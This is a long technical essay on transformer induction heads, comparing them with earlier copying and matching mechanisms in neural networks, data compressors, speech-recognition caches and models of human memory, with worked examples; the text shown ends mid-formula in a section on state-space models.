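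The order was reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Induction heads help a model use earlier text in general, but they explain few-shot learning poorly in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

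In the smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the loss difference no more than removing random heads, which conflicts with the clear effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models. The exclusion rule may partly explain this. It spares heads that do both jobs, so the experiment measures the contribution of heads that do only one and can't show how much of a shared head's effect comes from each job.

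Induction heads might still matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven models from the Pythia family, whose developers released copies saved during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. The models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion, close to the phase change that Olsson and colleagues had seen in other models. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time and kept rising.

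Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, but they found some function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They propose testing this idea directly by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

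### Copying words instead of tokens

A translation head can't work token by token, because a word may be one token in one language and four in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. If "waxwing" is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", a token-level induction head about to copy the word attends to "w". A head that copies the whole word should attend to "wing", because earlier research found that models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

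They identified token induction heads and concept induction heads by running the model on a repeated sequence ending in a word like "waxwing". They then copied one head's output at a time into a run where the first half of the sequence had been replaced. A token induction head should raise the probability of the next token, "w". A concept induction head should also raise the probability of the token after that, "ax", because it carries the whole word. They scored each head on both effects, and the two scores were uncorrelated across heads in each of four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The heads that scored highest on the second effect affected the later tokens of names at least three times as much as any head affected the later tokens of random sequences.

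Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group and gave the models a list of ten words followed by part of a second list. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the concept heads reduced accuracy when the second list contained translations, synonyms or antonyms, but not when it repeated the first. Disabling the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words with either group disabled. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for token heads in Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

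With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a patient might read "canary" as "parrot".

Concept heads and function-vector heads also affect translation differently. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The two groups overlap, though, and in both Llama models the highest-scoring concept head was also the highest-scoring function-vector head.

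How much of this supports Olsson and colleagues depends on what counts as an induction head. Their behavioural definition requires a head to copy random tokens, which concept heads generally do badly. Under the looser definition, where the match and the copy only have to be similar to the originals, concept heads qualify and induction explains more of what large models do. But the looser definition is harder to test, since many attention heads attend to something related to the current token and pass on information about it.

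## Did earlier neural networks already find a match and copy what followed?

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) described a trained network that followed almost the same rule as an induction head, three years before the transformer existed. Over the next few years, other researchers built matching or copying into networks for summarisation, dialogue and language modelling.

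### Looking up an item and moving one place on

A Neural Turing Machine (NTM) consists of a neural network, called the controller, and a memory with numbered rows, each holding a vector. To read, the controller gives each row M(i) a weight w(i) and receives the weighted average

r = Σ_i w(i) M(i)

The weights can't be negative and add up to one, so this is the same kind of average that an attention head takes. The NTM calculates the weights in several stages. First, the controller produces a key k and compares it with every row:

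w_c(i) = exp(β · sim(k, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β · sim(k, M(j)))

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. Graves and colleagues call this content-based addressing. A gate can then blend these weights with the ones from the previous time step. Next comes a shift. The controller gives a weight s to each permitted move, such as one row back, no move, or one row forward, and slides the weights along the memory:

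w_s(i) = Σ_j w_c(j) · s(i − j)

Suppose the rows hold perpendicular vectors for "Ada", "Quill" and "thanked", the key is the vector for "Ada", and β is 6. The first stage gives the rows weights of 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025. Shifting the weights forward one row changes them to 0.0025, 0.995 and 0.0025, so the NTM reads almost exactly the vector for "Quill". The shift can blur the weights, so a final stage sharpens them by raising each one to a power and rescaling. With a power of 3, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.002, 0.996 and 0.002.

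An induction head does the same steps in a different order. The previous-token head shifts the keys one place forward before the comparison, while the NTM compares first and then shifts the weights. Either way, the strength of the match determines the weight on the position after it.

Graves and colleagues tested the NTM on associative recall. During training, the network read a list of two to six items, saw one of them again, and had to output the item that had followed it. Each item consisted of three random six-bit vectors, and separate symbols marked where items began and ended. The task follows the A B C A pattern, with 18-bit items in place of tokens.

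The NTM's error fell to nearly zero within about 30,000 training sequences, while an LSTM without the external memory hadn't reached zero after a million. The NTM also handled lists longer than any it had trained on. With a feedforward controller, it was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, and its average error on lists of 15 was below 1 bit, compared with 18 bits for guessing.

They then examined what a trained NTM read and wrote during one test sequence. It seemed to jump straight to the start of the right answer, although nothing in the query resembled that item. This worked because, at each separator, the controller had written a compressed summary of the item it had just read, in the row before the next item. When the query arrived, the controller computed the same summary again, found the matching row, and shifted by one. The summary row has the same purpose as the information about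 "Ada" that a previous-token head leaves at the position of "Quill".

This explanation comes from observing a single sequence, without interventions like those Olsson and colleagues later used on induction heads. Graves and colleagues had also built the shift into the NTM, noting that it allows focus on a row "next to, but not on" the matching one. The network still had to learn what to store, what to look up and when to shift.

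Associative recall in the NTM is a precedent for the induction head. It follows the same rule of finding a match and copying what followed, and Graves and colleagues used that rule to explain how a trained network solved its task. By the broad definition, that explanation already counts as interpretability, so some of the credit belongs to earlier work within the field. The lookup and the shift came from network design, where they were meant to let a network learn simple programs.

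### Other ways to remember what followed

In another experiment, the NTM had to learn statistics from the sequence in front of it. Graves and colleagues generated sequences of 200 bits in which the probability of a 1 depended on the previous five bits. There are 32 possible five-bit contexts, and each sequence had its own randomly chosen table of 32 probabilities, so the network could only learn the table from the bits it had seen so far. The best possible prediction is

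P(next bit is 1) = (N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

where N₁ and N₀ count how often 1 and 0 have followed the current context. If the context has occurred three times, followed twice by 1 and once by 0, the answer is 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent. An ideal induction head that matched all five bits and averaged over the matches would give 67 per cent. After a single occurrence followed by 1, the head would give 100 per cent and the best estimate is 75, so plain copying is too confident when there are few matches.

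The NTM predicted slightly but significantly better than an LSTM, though it never quite reached the optimum. Whenever a context came up again, the NTM read from the same row, then wrote to that row one step later, after receiving the next bit. It wrote roughly opposite values after a 1 and after a 0. Graves and colleagues concluded that it was keeping a tally for each context. They traced one bad prediction to the use of the wrong row, because the network seemed to have confused the context 01101 with 01111. The NTM stores the outcome in the row that belongs to the context, so this method needs no shift.

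Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, stored recent events in a matrix of temporary connections instead of separate rows. At each time step, their recurrent network updates the matrix using its current hidden vector h(t):

A(t) = d · A(t−1) + η h(t)h(t)ᵀ

The decay rate d was usually 0.95, so after ten more steps a stored vector has 60 per cent of its original influence. Multiplying this matrix by a new hidden vector h gives

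A(t)h = η Σ_τ d^(t−τ) h(τ) [h(τ) · h]

The term in square brackets measures how well an old hidden vector matches the new one, so the multiplication returns a sum of old hidden vectors in which better matches count for more. Ba and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a form of attention. They credit Hinton and Plaut (1987) and Schmidhuber (1993) with earlier proposals for fast weights.

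The test used strings of letters and digits such as "c9k8j3f1??c", to which the correct answer is 9. With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network made errors on 1.8 per cent of test strings and an LSTM on 60.8 per cent. With 50 units, the figures were 0 and 1.85 per cent, and with 100 units neither network made any errors. Since the LSTM learned the task without fast weights, success on it doesn't show how a network finds the answer.

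The fast-weight equations have no step that moves from a match to the next position, but the recurrent connections can make up for this. The hidden vector after "9" depends partly on the previous hidden vector, so it can hold both "c" and "9", and a later match on "c" can retrieve it. If the trained network works this way, its recurrence does the job of a previous-token head. Ba and colleagues compared error rates and learning speed on this task, but those comparisons don't show whether the network works this way.

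### Copying words from a source text

Most copying mechanisms of this period belonged to encoder-decoder networks, in which an encoder reads a source text and a decoder writes an output. An ordinary decoder chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't produce a name outside that vocabulary. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) used attention as the output, so the network selects the input position that gets the most attention (*Hierarchical Pointer Net Parsing*, 2019). Vinyals and colleagues applied this to three combinatorial problems in which the possible answers were positions in the input.

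See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, combined pointing with an ordinary vocabulary to summarise news articles:

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (total attention on occurrences of w)

The network learns to adjust p_gen, a number between 0 and 1, at each step. If p_gen is 0.3 and two occurrences of "Buhari" receive attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2, copying contributes (1 − 0.3) × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.49 to that name's probability. On an article about Muhammadu Buhari's election in Nigeria, the network without a pointer wrote unknown-word symbols in place of his name, and the pointer-generator copied it correctly. The pointer added 1,153 parameters to about 21.5 million. It raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, from 31.3 to 36.4.

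These networks copy the word they attend to, but they needn't find it by matching the current word to an earlier occurrence. The decoder can attend to "Buhari" because a summary should name the president. The networks therefore lack one of the two steps that define an induction head, which makes them related mechanisms rather than precedents.

CopyNet is closer. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, gave it a "selective read", which looks in the source for the word the decoder has just written:

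ζ(y_{t−1}) = Σ_τ ρ_τ h_τ, with ρ_τ = 0 unless x_τ = y_{t−1}

Here x_τ is the source word at position τ, h_τ is the encoder's state there, and y_{t−1} is the last output word. If the decoder has just written "Ada", the selective read returns the encoder's state at "Ada" in the source, and the decoder uses it to choose the next word. Gu and colleagues thought the decoder learned to use this state to move one place to the right in the source, which they wrote as "location ← location+1". The encoder reads the source in both directions, so its state at "Ada" can also hold information about "Quill".

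They conceded that this was hard to verify directly, but they had some evidence from copying random strings. Each test rule turned one string of symbols into another, with a slot x filled by a random sequence of 1 to 15 symbols. When the output had to contain x once, CopyNet got the whole output right 93.7 per cent of the time, against 69.4 per cent for a network with ordinary attention. When it had to contain x twice, the figures were 98.3 and 22.3 per cent. The symbols' meaning couldn't help, as in the later tests of induction heads on random tokens. This makes it likely that CopyNet learned to find its place and move forward, but the test measured outputs and not the internal steps.

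*Sequential Copying Networks* (2018) describes a design in which less of the copying had to be learned. Its copying module selects a start and an end position in the source and copies the whole span, so the network doesn't have to locate its position in the source again after each word.

### Copying from the text so far

An induction head copies from the same text that it is continuing. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, built this kind of copying into an LSTM language model. From the latest hidden state h_t, the model computes a query q and compares it with recent hidden states:

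q = tanh(Wh_t + b)

a = softmax(q · h_1, q · h_2, …)

The attention on position i then counts towards the word at position i. If the model compared h_t with the earlier states directly, the best match after "Ada" would usually be another state at "Ada", and the model would copy "Ada" instead of "Quill". Merity and colleagues raised the related problem that the latest state would match itself too well. The state at "Quill" also carries traces of the preceding "Ada", and the learned matrix W lets the model learn a query that matches those traces instead.

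The softmax also includes a score for an extra vector, the sentinel. Attention on the sentinel makes the model rely on its ordinary vocabulary prediction, much as trained induction heads attend to the start marker when they find no match.

Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, found a simpler solution. Their neural cache stores each hidden state h_i together with the word that came next, x_{i+1}. To predict the word after position t, it compares h_t with all the stored states, and each of them votes for the word stored with it:

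p_cache(w) ∝ Σ_i 1[w = x_{i+1}] · exp(θ h_t · h_i)

The term 1[w = x_{i+1}] is 1 if w is the stored word and 0 otherwise, θ controls how strongly the best matches dominate, and ∝ means that the votes still have to be divided by their total. In the same notation, an induction head that matches single tokens adds the following to the logit of w, apart from a small contribution from the first position:

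Δlogit(w) ∝ Σ_i OV(w, x_{i+1}) · exp(e_tᵀ W e_i)

Here e_t and e_i are token embeddings, and W is the product W_QK W_OV from the shifted-key score. OV(w, x) is the entry for w and x in the head's OV table.

| Step | Neural cache | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | h_t, the current hidden state | e_t, the current token |
| What it compares this with | h_i, each earlier hidden state | e_i, each earlier token |
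| How it scores a match | exp(θ h_t · h_i) | exp(e_tᵀ W e_i) |
| How it gets to the next word | it stores h_i with x_{i+1} | a previous-token head writes information about token i at position i+1 |
| How it copies | 1[w = x_{i+1}] | OV(w, x_{i+1}) |

If W is θ times the identity matrix and the OV table makes each token promote only itself, the two sums differ only in what they compare. The cache compares hidden states, which reflect the whole preceding text and are used to predict the next word. So it can match two places where the network predicts similar next words, even if the most recent words differ.

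They also affect the final prediction differently. The cache mixes two sets of probabilities:

p(w) = (1 − λ) · p_vocab(w) + λ · p_cache(w)

In the toy model, the direct route gives "Quill" a probability of 4 per cent after the second "Ada". If λ is 0.2 and the cache gives "Quill" a probability close to 1, the mixture gives "Quill" about 23 per cent and "Lovelace" 68 per cent. An induction head instead adds to the logit for "Quill", which raised its probability to 87 per cent in the same example.

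With λ fixed, the cache also has no equivalent of the sentinel, so it influences the prediction even when nothing matches well. This hurt performance on part of LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. On a control set, where the target word had appeared earlier in only 14 per cent of passages, the cache increased perplexity (e raised to the average loss in nats) from 94 to 129. On the development set, where the target had appeared earlier in more than 83 per cent of passages, perplexity fell from 4,088 to 138.

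Adding the cache to a language model requires no further training. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a cache of 2,000 words lowered an LSTM's perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9. A cache of 100 words lowered it to 81.6, close to the 80.8 of the pointer sentinel model, which had to learn its query. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the method to millions of stored states with an approximate search for the nearest ones.

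The neural cache is the closest match to the induction head's formula. It is a clear precedent for how induction heads work, but not for how they are used in interpretability. Grave and colleagues added the cache to improve predictions, and they already knew how it worked because they had written the rule themselves.

### What training had to discover

These systems divide the work between designers and training in different ways:

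| System | Finding the match | Moving to what followed | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | comparison built in, key learned | shift built in, its use learned | reading built in, output learned |
| Fast weights | comparison built in, hidden states learned | no built-in step, possibly learned through recurrence | learned |
| Pointer networks and pointer-generators | learned scoring, with no need for a repeated word | no separate step | built in |
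| CopyNet | exact word match built in | probably learned | built in |
| Pointer sentinel model | query learned | learned as part of the query | built in |
| Neural cache | comparison built in, hidden states learned | built in | built in |
| Induction head | comparison built in, queries and keys learned | learned | learned |

Transformers also have part of the mechanism built in, since the dot product, softmax and weighted average do much the same work as content-based addressing in the NTM. But they have no built-in shift, and no built-in rule that attending to a word should make that word more likely. Training has to produce the shift in one head, the copying in another, and a match between the subspaces through which the two communicate. In none of the earlier systems did an ordinary language model learn all of this from next-word prediction alone.

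### Possible sightings in transformers

Someone might still have noticed such heads in a transformer before Elhage and colleagues described them in December 2021. Music is a good place to look because it is so repetitive. In *Music Transformer*, Huang, Vaswani and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer that could continue a given motif coherently and produce about a minute of piano music with a consistent structure. They made each head's attention depend on the distance between two notes as well as on their content, which should make it easy for a head to attend one step back. They also described self-attention as a generalisation of self-similarity, which compares every part of a piece with every other part but uses the same representation for both, rather than separate queries and keys.

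One would expect a model with induction heads to continue a motif, but this behavior doesn't show which heads are responsible or where they attend. In 2022, *Multitrack Music Transformer* still described existing attention studies of music models as case studies of a few selected samples.

The best candidate for an early sighting is in GPT-2 small. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) visualised individual heads on example sentences and calculated averages over Wikipedia text. They found that head 11 in layer 4 attended to the previous token. Its attention hardly varied with the content of the sentence, but it matched grammatical relations better than any other head in the model, because the previous word in their texts had a 42 per cent chance of being grammatically linked to the current one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs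 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later identified the same head as a previous-token head using a different method.

Vig and Belinkov also found that, on average, 57 per cent of attention went to the first token. They excluded this attention from their averages as uninformative. Heads apparently attended to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant, and induction heads do the same.

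They captioned another head "Focuses on words in repeated phrases". An induction head fits this description, but so does a head that attends to an earlier copy of the current word, like the two that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example where the two kinds of head differ. A small transformer's vocabulary splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name appears again, an induction head at "D" should attend to the earlier "urs", while the other kind would attend to the earlier "D".

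Ordinary sentences suit this test poorly because they rarely repeat phrases and a head may attend to a word for many reasons. Vig and Belinkov's sentences averaged fewer than 28 tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) ran a more controlled test on GPT-2 small, using repeated random tokens. GPT-2 small contains induction heads, so the 2019 picture may well show one, but its caption describes only where the head attends, not the rule it follows.

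## Did data compression and memory research already have the same rule?

Lossless compression depends on prediction. If a program gives the next symbol a probability p, an arithmetic coder can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol given a probability of 25 per cent takes about 2 bits, and one given 50 per cent takes about 1. This number of bits is the same quantity as a language model's loss, which is usually measured in nats. Any rule that helps a language model predict text can therefore also help compress it. Programmers were using earlier matches in the text to compress files decades before the transformer.

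### From copying to matching

The compression program gzip uses LZ77, a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. LZ77 replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier occurrence (Mahoney, 2002, *The PAQ1 Data Compression Program*). In "Ada Quill thanked Ada Quill", the second "Ada Quill" becomes an instruction to go back 18 characters and copy 9. But the compressor chooses that pointer by looking ahead at the text it is about to store, without predicting anything from the preceding words. LZ77 therefore lacks the matching step of an induction head and isn't a precedent for induction heads.

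*Data Compression Using Adaptive Coding and Partial String Matching* (Cleary and Witten, 1984) introduced prediction by partial matching (PPM), a method that matches the preceding text. PPM takes the last few characters, finds the longest stretch of them that has occurred before, and counts which characters followed it. If the next character has never followed that stretch, the program stores an "escape" code and tries a shorter stretch. A later variant of PPM is built into 7-Zip and WinRAR.

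The match model, a component of the PAQ family of compressors, is simpler still. According to *Data Compression Explained*, it finds the last occurrence of a long context and "predicts whatever symbol came next". Mahoney's PAQ1 keeps the most recent 4 megabytes of text and an index from each eight-byte sequence to the position just after its last occurrence. When the current eight bytes are in the index, the program goes to that position and predicts the bits it finds there, moving forward until a prediction fails. Mahoney thought one match was enough because long matches predict well and usually give the same prediction. A previous-token head in a transformer provides the same link between a context and the position just after it.

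PPM and the match model both find an earlier match and predict what followed it, so they are precedents for how the induction head works. Their designers wanted smaller files and had no trained network to explain, so neither is a precedent for the concept's use in interpretability.

### One string, four predictions

Mahoney illustrates the difference between compressors by asking how likely "t" is to be the next letter after a text that contains "can" three times, then "cat", then "ca" again.

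PPM finds four earlier occurrences of "ca", three followed by "n" and one by "t". If we ignore the possibility of a new letter, it gives "t" a probability of 25 per cent. Mahoney considers this too low, because recent text is usually a better guide than older text. Weighting each occurrence by 1 divided by its age would raise the probability to 48 per cent.

A match model uses only the latest occurrence, so it predicts "t". PAQ1 requires a longer match, but the rule works the same way with two letters. ZPAQ, a later program in the family, gives each predicted bit a probability of 1 − 1/(8L) after a match of L bytes, or 94 per cent for a two-byte match. The codes for "n" and "t" share their first three bits and first differ at the fourth.

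When the toy induction head processes the string, with each letter as a token, it matches the current "a" with the four earlier ones and divides nearly all its attention equally among the letters that followed them. With an OV strength of 5, it adds 3.75 to the logit of "n" and 1.25 to that of "t". If the two letters otherwise have equal logits and no other letter is possible, the probability of "t" is 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8 per cent.

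| Method | What it does with the four matches | Probability of "t" |
|---|---|---|
| PPM | counts them equally | 25% |
| Weighting by 1/age | counts recent ones more | 48% |
| Match model | follows the latest one | 94% |
| Toy induction head | averages them and adds the result to the logits | 8% |

All four methods find the same matches and produce the same two candidate letters. The induction head gives "n" a higher probability than the other methods do because the final softmax exaggerates a majority. An OV strength of 2.2 would give the head PPM's 25 per cent on this string, but no single strength would reproduce PPM's proportions on every string. A trained head could also give recent matches more weight if position affected its attention scores, which it doesn't in the toy model.

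PAQ programs later began to combine predictions much as a transformer does. From 2005 they used a method called logistic mixing:

p = squash(w₁ · stretch(p₁) + w₂ · stretch(p₂) + …)

Here stretch(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) converts a probability into a logit, and squash converts it back. Suppose a match of eight bytes gives the next bit a 98.4 per cent chance of being 1, while another model puts the chance at 4 per cent. With both weights equal to 1, the logits add up to 4.14 − 3.18 = 0.96, so the combined probability is 72 per cent. Averaging the two probabilities would give 51 per cent. After every bit, the program also adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the last prediction. The neural cache mixes probabilities rather than logits, so in this respect a PAQ compressor with a match model resembles an induction head more than the neural cache does.

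### Caches in speech recognition

Words that have appeared recently are more likely to appear again, even without a matching context. Mahoney found that in Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, three-character sequences 100 characters apart were identical 0.193 per cent of the time, compared with 0.157 per cent for those 100,000 characters apart. Speech-recognition researchers had already built this tendency into their language models.

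Kuhn's *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* (1988) proposed keeping a cache of the 200 most recent words for each part of speech. The model mixed a word's share of the cache for its part of speech with its long-run frequency. In a preliminary test, giving the cache a weight of 0.2 multiplied the estimated probability of the correct word by an average of 2.3 for singular nouns and 5.1 for prepositions. Kuhn had expected nouns to benefit more, since a topic makes certain nouns frequent for a while. Kuhn and de Mori presented the approach in a 1990 journal article, *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*. Clarkson and Robinson's *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache* made the boost from each occurrence of a word fade with time.

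This kind of cache ignores which word came last. After "Ada Quill thanked Ada", a single cache for all words would give "Ada" a probability of 50 per cent and "Quill" and "thanked" 25 per cent each, whatever order the four words came in. The cache raises the probability of recent words but has no matching step, so it isn't a precedent for the induction head.

Some caches did match context, however. *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition* (Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues, 1991) used counts of single words, pairs and triples in the recent text. In the toy sentence, the pair counts give "Quill" a probability of 100 per cent after "Ada", because no other word has followed "Ada". On about 4,000 words of dictated insurance documents, perplexity was 262 without a cache, 230 with single-word counts and 202 with pairs and triples as well. Predicting from the pair counts is the induction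 rule, used in a language model 30 years before Elhage and colleagues described it in transformers. In actual speech recognition, though, the full cache was only very slightly better than single-word counts.

### Remembering what came next

Psychologists have considered similar rules for human memory. One old theory of how people recall a list in order is chaining, in which each item is linked to the next and recalling one brings back its successor. A simple neural network can store such a chain. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, one of the earliest models to link one set of vectors, the keys, to another set, the values. The links are stored in a matrix,

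M = Σ_n k_nᵀ v_n

and multiplying a query q by the matrix gives

qM = Σ_n (q · k_n) v_n

As with fast weights, values count for more when their keys better match the query. To store a sequence, we make each item a key and the next item its value. If "Ada", "Quill" and "thanked" are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then M = Adaᵀ Quill + Quillᵀ thanked, and querying M with "Ada" returns "Quill" exactly. This is the neural cache's sum without the exponential. A chain stored this way is a precedent for the rule's operation, since each pair links an item to the one that follows it.

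In free recall, people may recall a list in any order, and they don't strictly follow a chain. *Associative retrieval processes in free recall* (Kahana, 1996) introduced a way to measure the order they use. The lag is the distance in the studied list from the word just recalled to the next word recalled. If someone recalls the fifth word and then the sixth, the lag is +1, and if they go from the fifth to the third, it is −2. Dividing the number of recalls at each lag by the number of times that lag was possible gives a set of probabilities called the conditional response probability curve. Psifr's *Recall order*, a guide to software for this analysis, gives the example of a person who has recalled items 6, 1 and 4, in that order, from a list of six. Only 2, 3 and 5 remain, so the possible lags are −2, −1 and +1.

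Kahana calculated these curves for six sets of data from earlier experiments, and all had much the same shape. People were about three times as likely to move to an adjacent item as to a distant one, and about twice as likely to move forward one place as back one place. They also made the forward move faster. But when people study pairs of words and then receive one word as a cue for the other, they do about equally well in both directions, so this forward asymmetry isn't a feature of all human memory.

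A leading model of free recall at the time assumed that links between items were equally strong in both directions, so it couldn't reproduce the asymmetry. Kahana improved its fit partly by giving forward and backward links separate strengths, but this put the asymmetry in by hand. Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, found a way to derive it. In their temporal context model, a vector t represents the current mental context and changes a little with every word:

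t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^IN

Here t_i^IN is the context associated with word i from earlier experience, β sets how much of it enters t, and ρ keeps the length of t equal to 1. The model links each word to the context in which it appeared. When a person recalls the word, they retrieve both the list context t_i and t_i^IN, and this mixture becomes part of the cue for the next recall.

Suppose β is 0.6 and ρ is 0.8. The list context at word i overlaps by 0.8 with the context at each neighbouring word. The word's own contribution enters the context only when the word appears, so it overlaps with the next word's context by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and with the previous word's context by 0. If both parts of the cue count equally, the next word scores 1.28 and the previous word 0.80, before rescaling. A softmax turns these scores into recall probabilities, so the next word is favoured but the previous one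 is still possible.

Howard and Kahana's model contains an approximate version of the induction rule. It finds the context in which the current item appeared before and makes the item that followed more likely, but not certain, to come next. The model is therefore a partial precedent for the operation, but not for its use in interpretability, because it explained people's behaviour rather than a trained network's.

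### Fitting a memory model to attention heads

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR), a later model with the same drifting context. CMR links each word to the context just before it. If β is 1, that context is only the preceding word, and CMR follows the induction rule exactly, recalling the list in its original order.

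The comparison also extends to the steps in between:

| CMR | Transformer |
|---|---|
| word vector | token embedding |
| context just before a word | position information |
| matrix that retrieves a context from a word | first-layer head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position |
| matrix that retrieves a word from a context | second-layer induction head that uses the retrieved position in its query |
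| comparison with the studied words | unembedding |

CMR's matrices work like attention heads without a softmax. They match the Q-composition version of the induction circuit, but Elhage and colleagues found the K-composition version in their own models. CMR also updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer with position embeddings has all its positions at once. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deep transformers might build something like CMR's context in the residual stream, but they didn't test this.

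They tested how heads behave by giving models a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, then averaging each head's attention scores by lag, as Kahana had done with recalls. Induction heads in GPT-2 small attended most to the token after the earlier match, a lag of +1. They also gave higher scores to nearby positions than to distant ones, and to later positions than to earlier ones. The peak at +1 follows from the definition of an induction head, but that definition doesn't require the scores at other lags to look like human recall.

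To measure the resemblance, Ji-An and colleagues fitted four CMR parameters to each head's curve and called the mean squared error the CMR distance. Across 12 models, including GPT-2, Pythia models of several sizes, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, the average distance was 0.11 for the 20 strongest induction heads. A Gaussian curve with the same number of parameters gave 1.0. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those from human experiments.

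CMR clearly describes these curves better than a Gaussian does, but a Gaussian is a fairly weak baseline. CMR also closely fitted a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token, with its peak at lag 0. A low CMR distance therefore can't show that a head follows the induction rule, let alone that it reaches its result by CMR's steps.

Ji-An and colleagues next removed the 10 per cent of heads with the lowest CMR distances and measured in-context learning on ordinary text, comparing the 50th and 500th tokens as Olsson and colleagues had. Most models did worse than they did after losing the same number of random heads. But strong induction heads tend to have low CMR distances, so one would expect this result even if the resemblance to human memory were incidental. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that other characteristics of the heads might be responsible, and that the remaining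 heads may compensate for those removed.

### Keys and values in the brain

Researchers have linked these memory models to parts of the brain. Howard, Fotedar and colleagues proposed that the entorhinal cortex maintains the drifting context and that the hippocampus retrieves earlier states of it. Gershman and colleagues proposed more broadly that the medial temporal lobe, which contains both structures, stores keys and the neocortex stores values. They compared the keys to a book's index and the values to its text. Separating keys from values allows a memory system to make its keys easy to tell apart without distorting what it stores.

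In Kohonen's memory, the match between a query and a key is a dot product. Adding a transformer's scaling and softmax turns the lookup into an attention step. How neurons might do this is an open question. Gershman and colleagues discuss several proposals, including one in which astrocytes, brain cells that aren't neurons, calculate the matches and adjust the strength of connections between neurons.

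This comparison concerns attention in general more than induction heads. A key-value memory returns whatever is stored with the best-matching key, which may not be the item that came next. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory, with its past inputs as keys and its past error signals as values. Evidence of keys and values in the brain would therefore support a resemblance to a very large class of networks. To find something like an induction head, neuroscientists would also need evidence that the brain stores each item with a key for the item before it, or retrieves a position and moves one place forward.

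## Do networks without attention arrive at the same rule?

Compressors, speech recognisers and transformers may all use the induction rule simply because text repeats itself. If so, networks without attention should learn it too, and the rule's earlier versions are best seen as repeated solutions to one prediction problem. Engineers have built many networks without attention because attention requires so much computation. A transformer compares each new query with every earlier key, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

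A state-space model instead keeps a state of fixed size, x, and updates it with each input u:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

In early versions the matrices A, B, C and D were the same for every token, so the model couldn't store one token and ignore another.

### Induction as a design test

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, took two tests from Olsson and colleagues' work on in-context learning. In the "induction head" test, a network reads 30 tokens and has to recall the one that followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer "2". Two existing state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did much worse than attention:

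| Two-layer network | Induction head test (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues designed H3 to fix this. Each H3 layer computes queries, keys and values, as attention does, but passes the keys through a small state-space model that remembers the last few inputs. At "Quill" in the toy sentence, this model can supply the key for "Ada". The layer multiplies that key by the value for "Quill" and stores the product in a second, longer-lasting state. When "Ada" returns, its query retrieves "Quill". If nothing fades from the second state, the output is

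Σ_j (q_i · k_{j−1}) v_j

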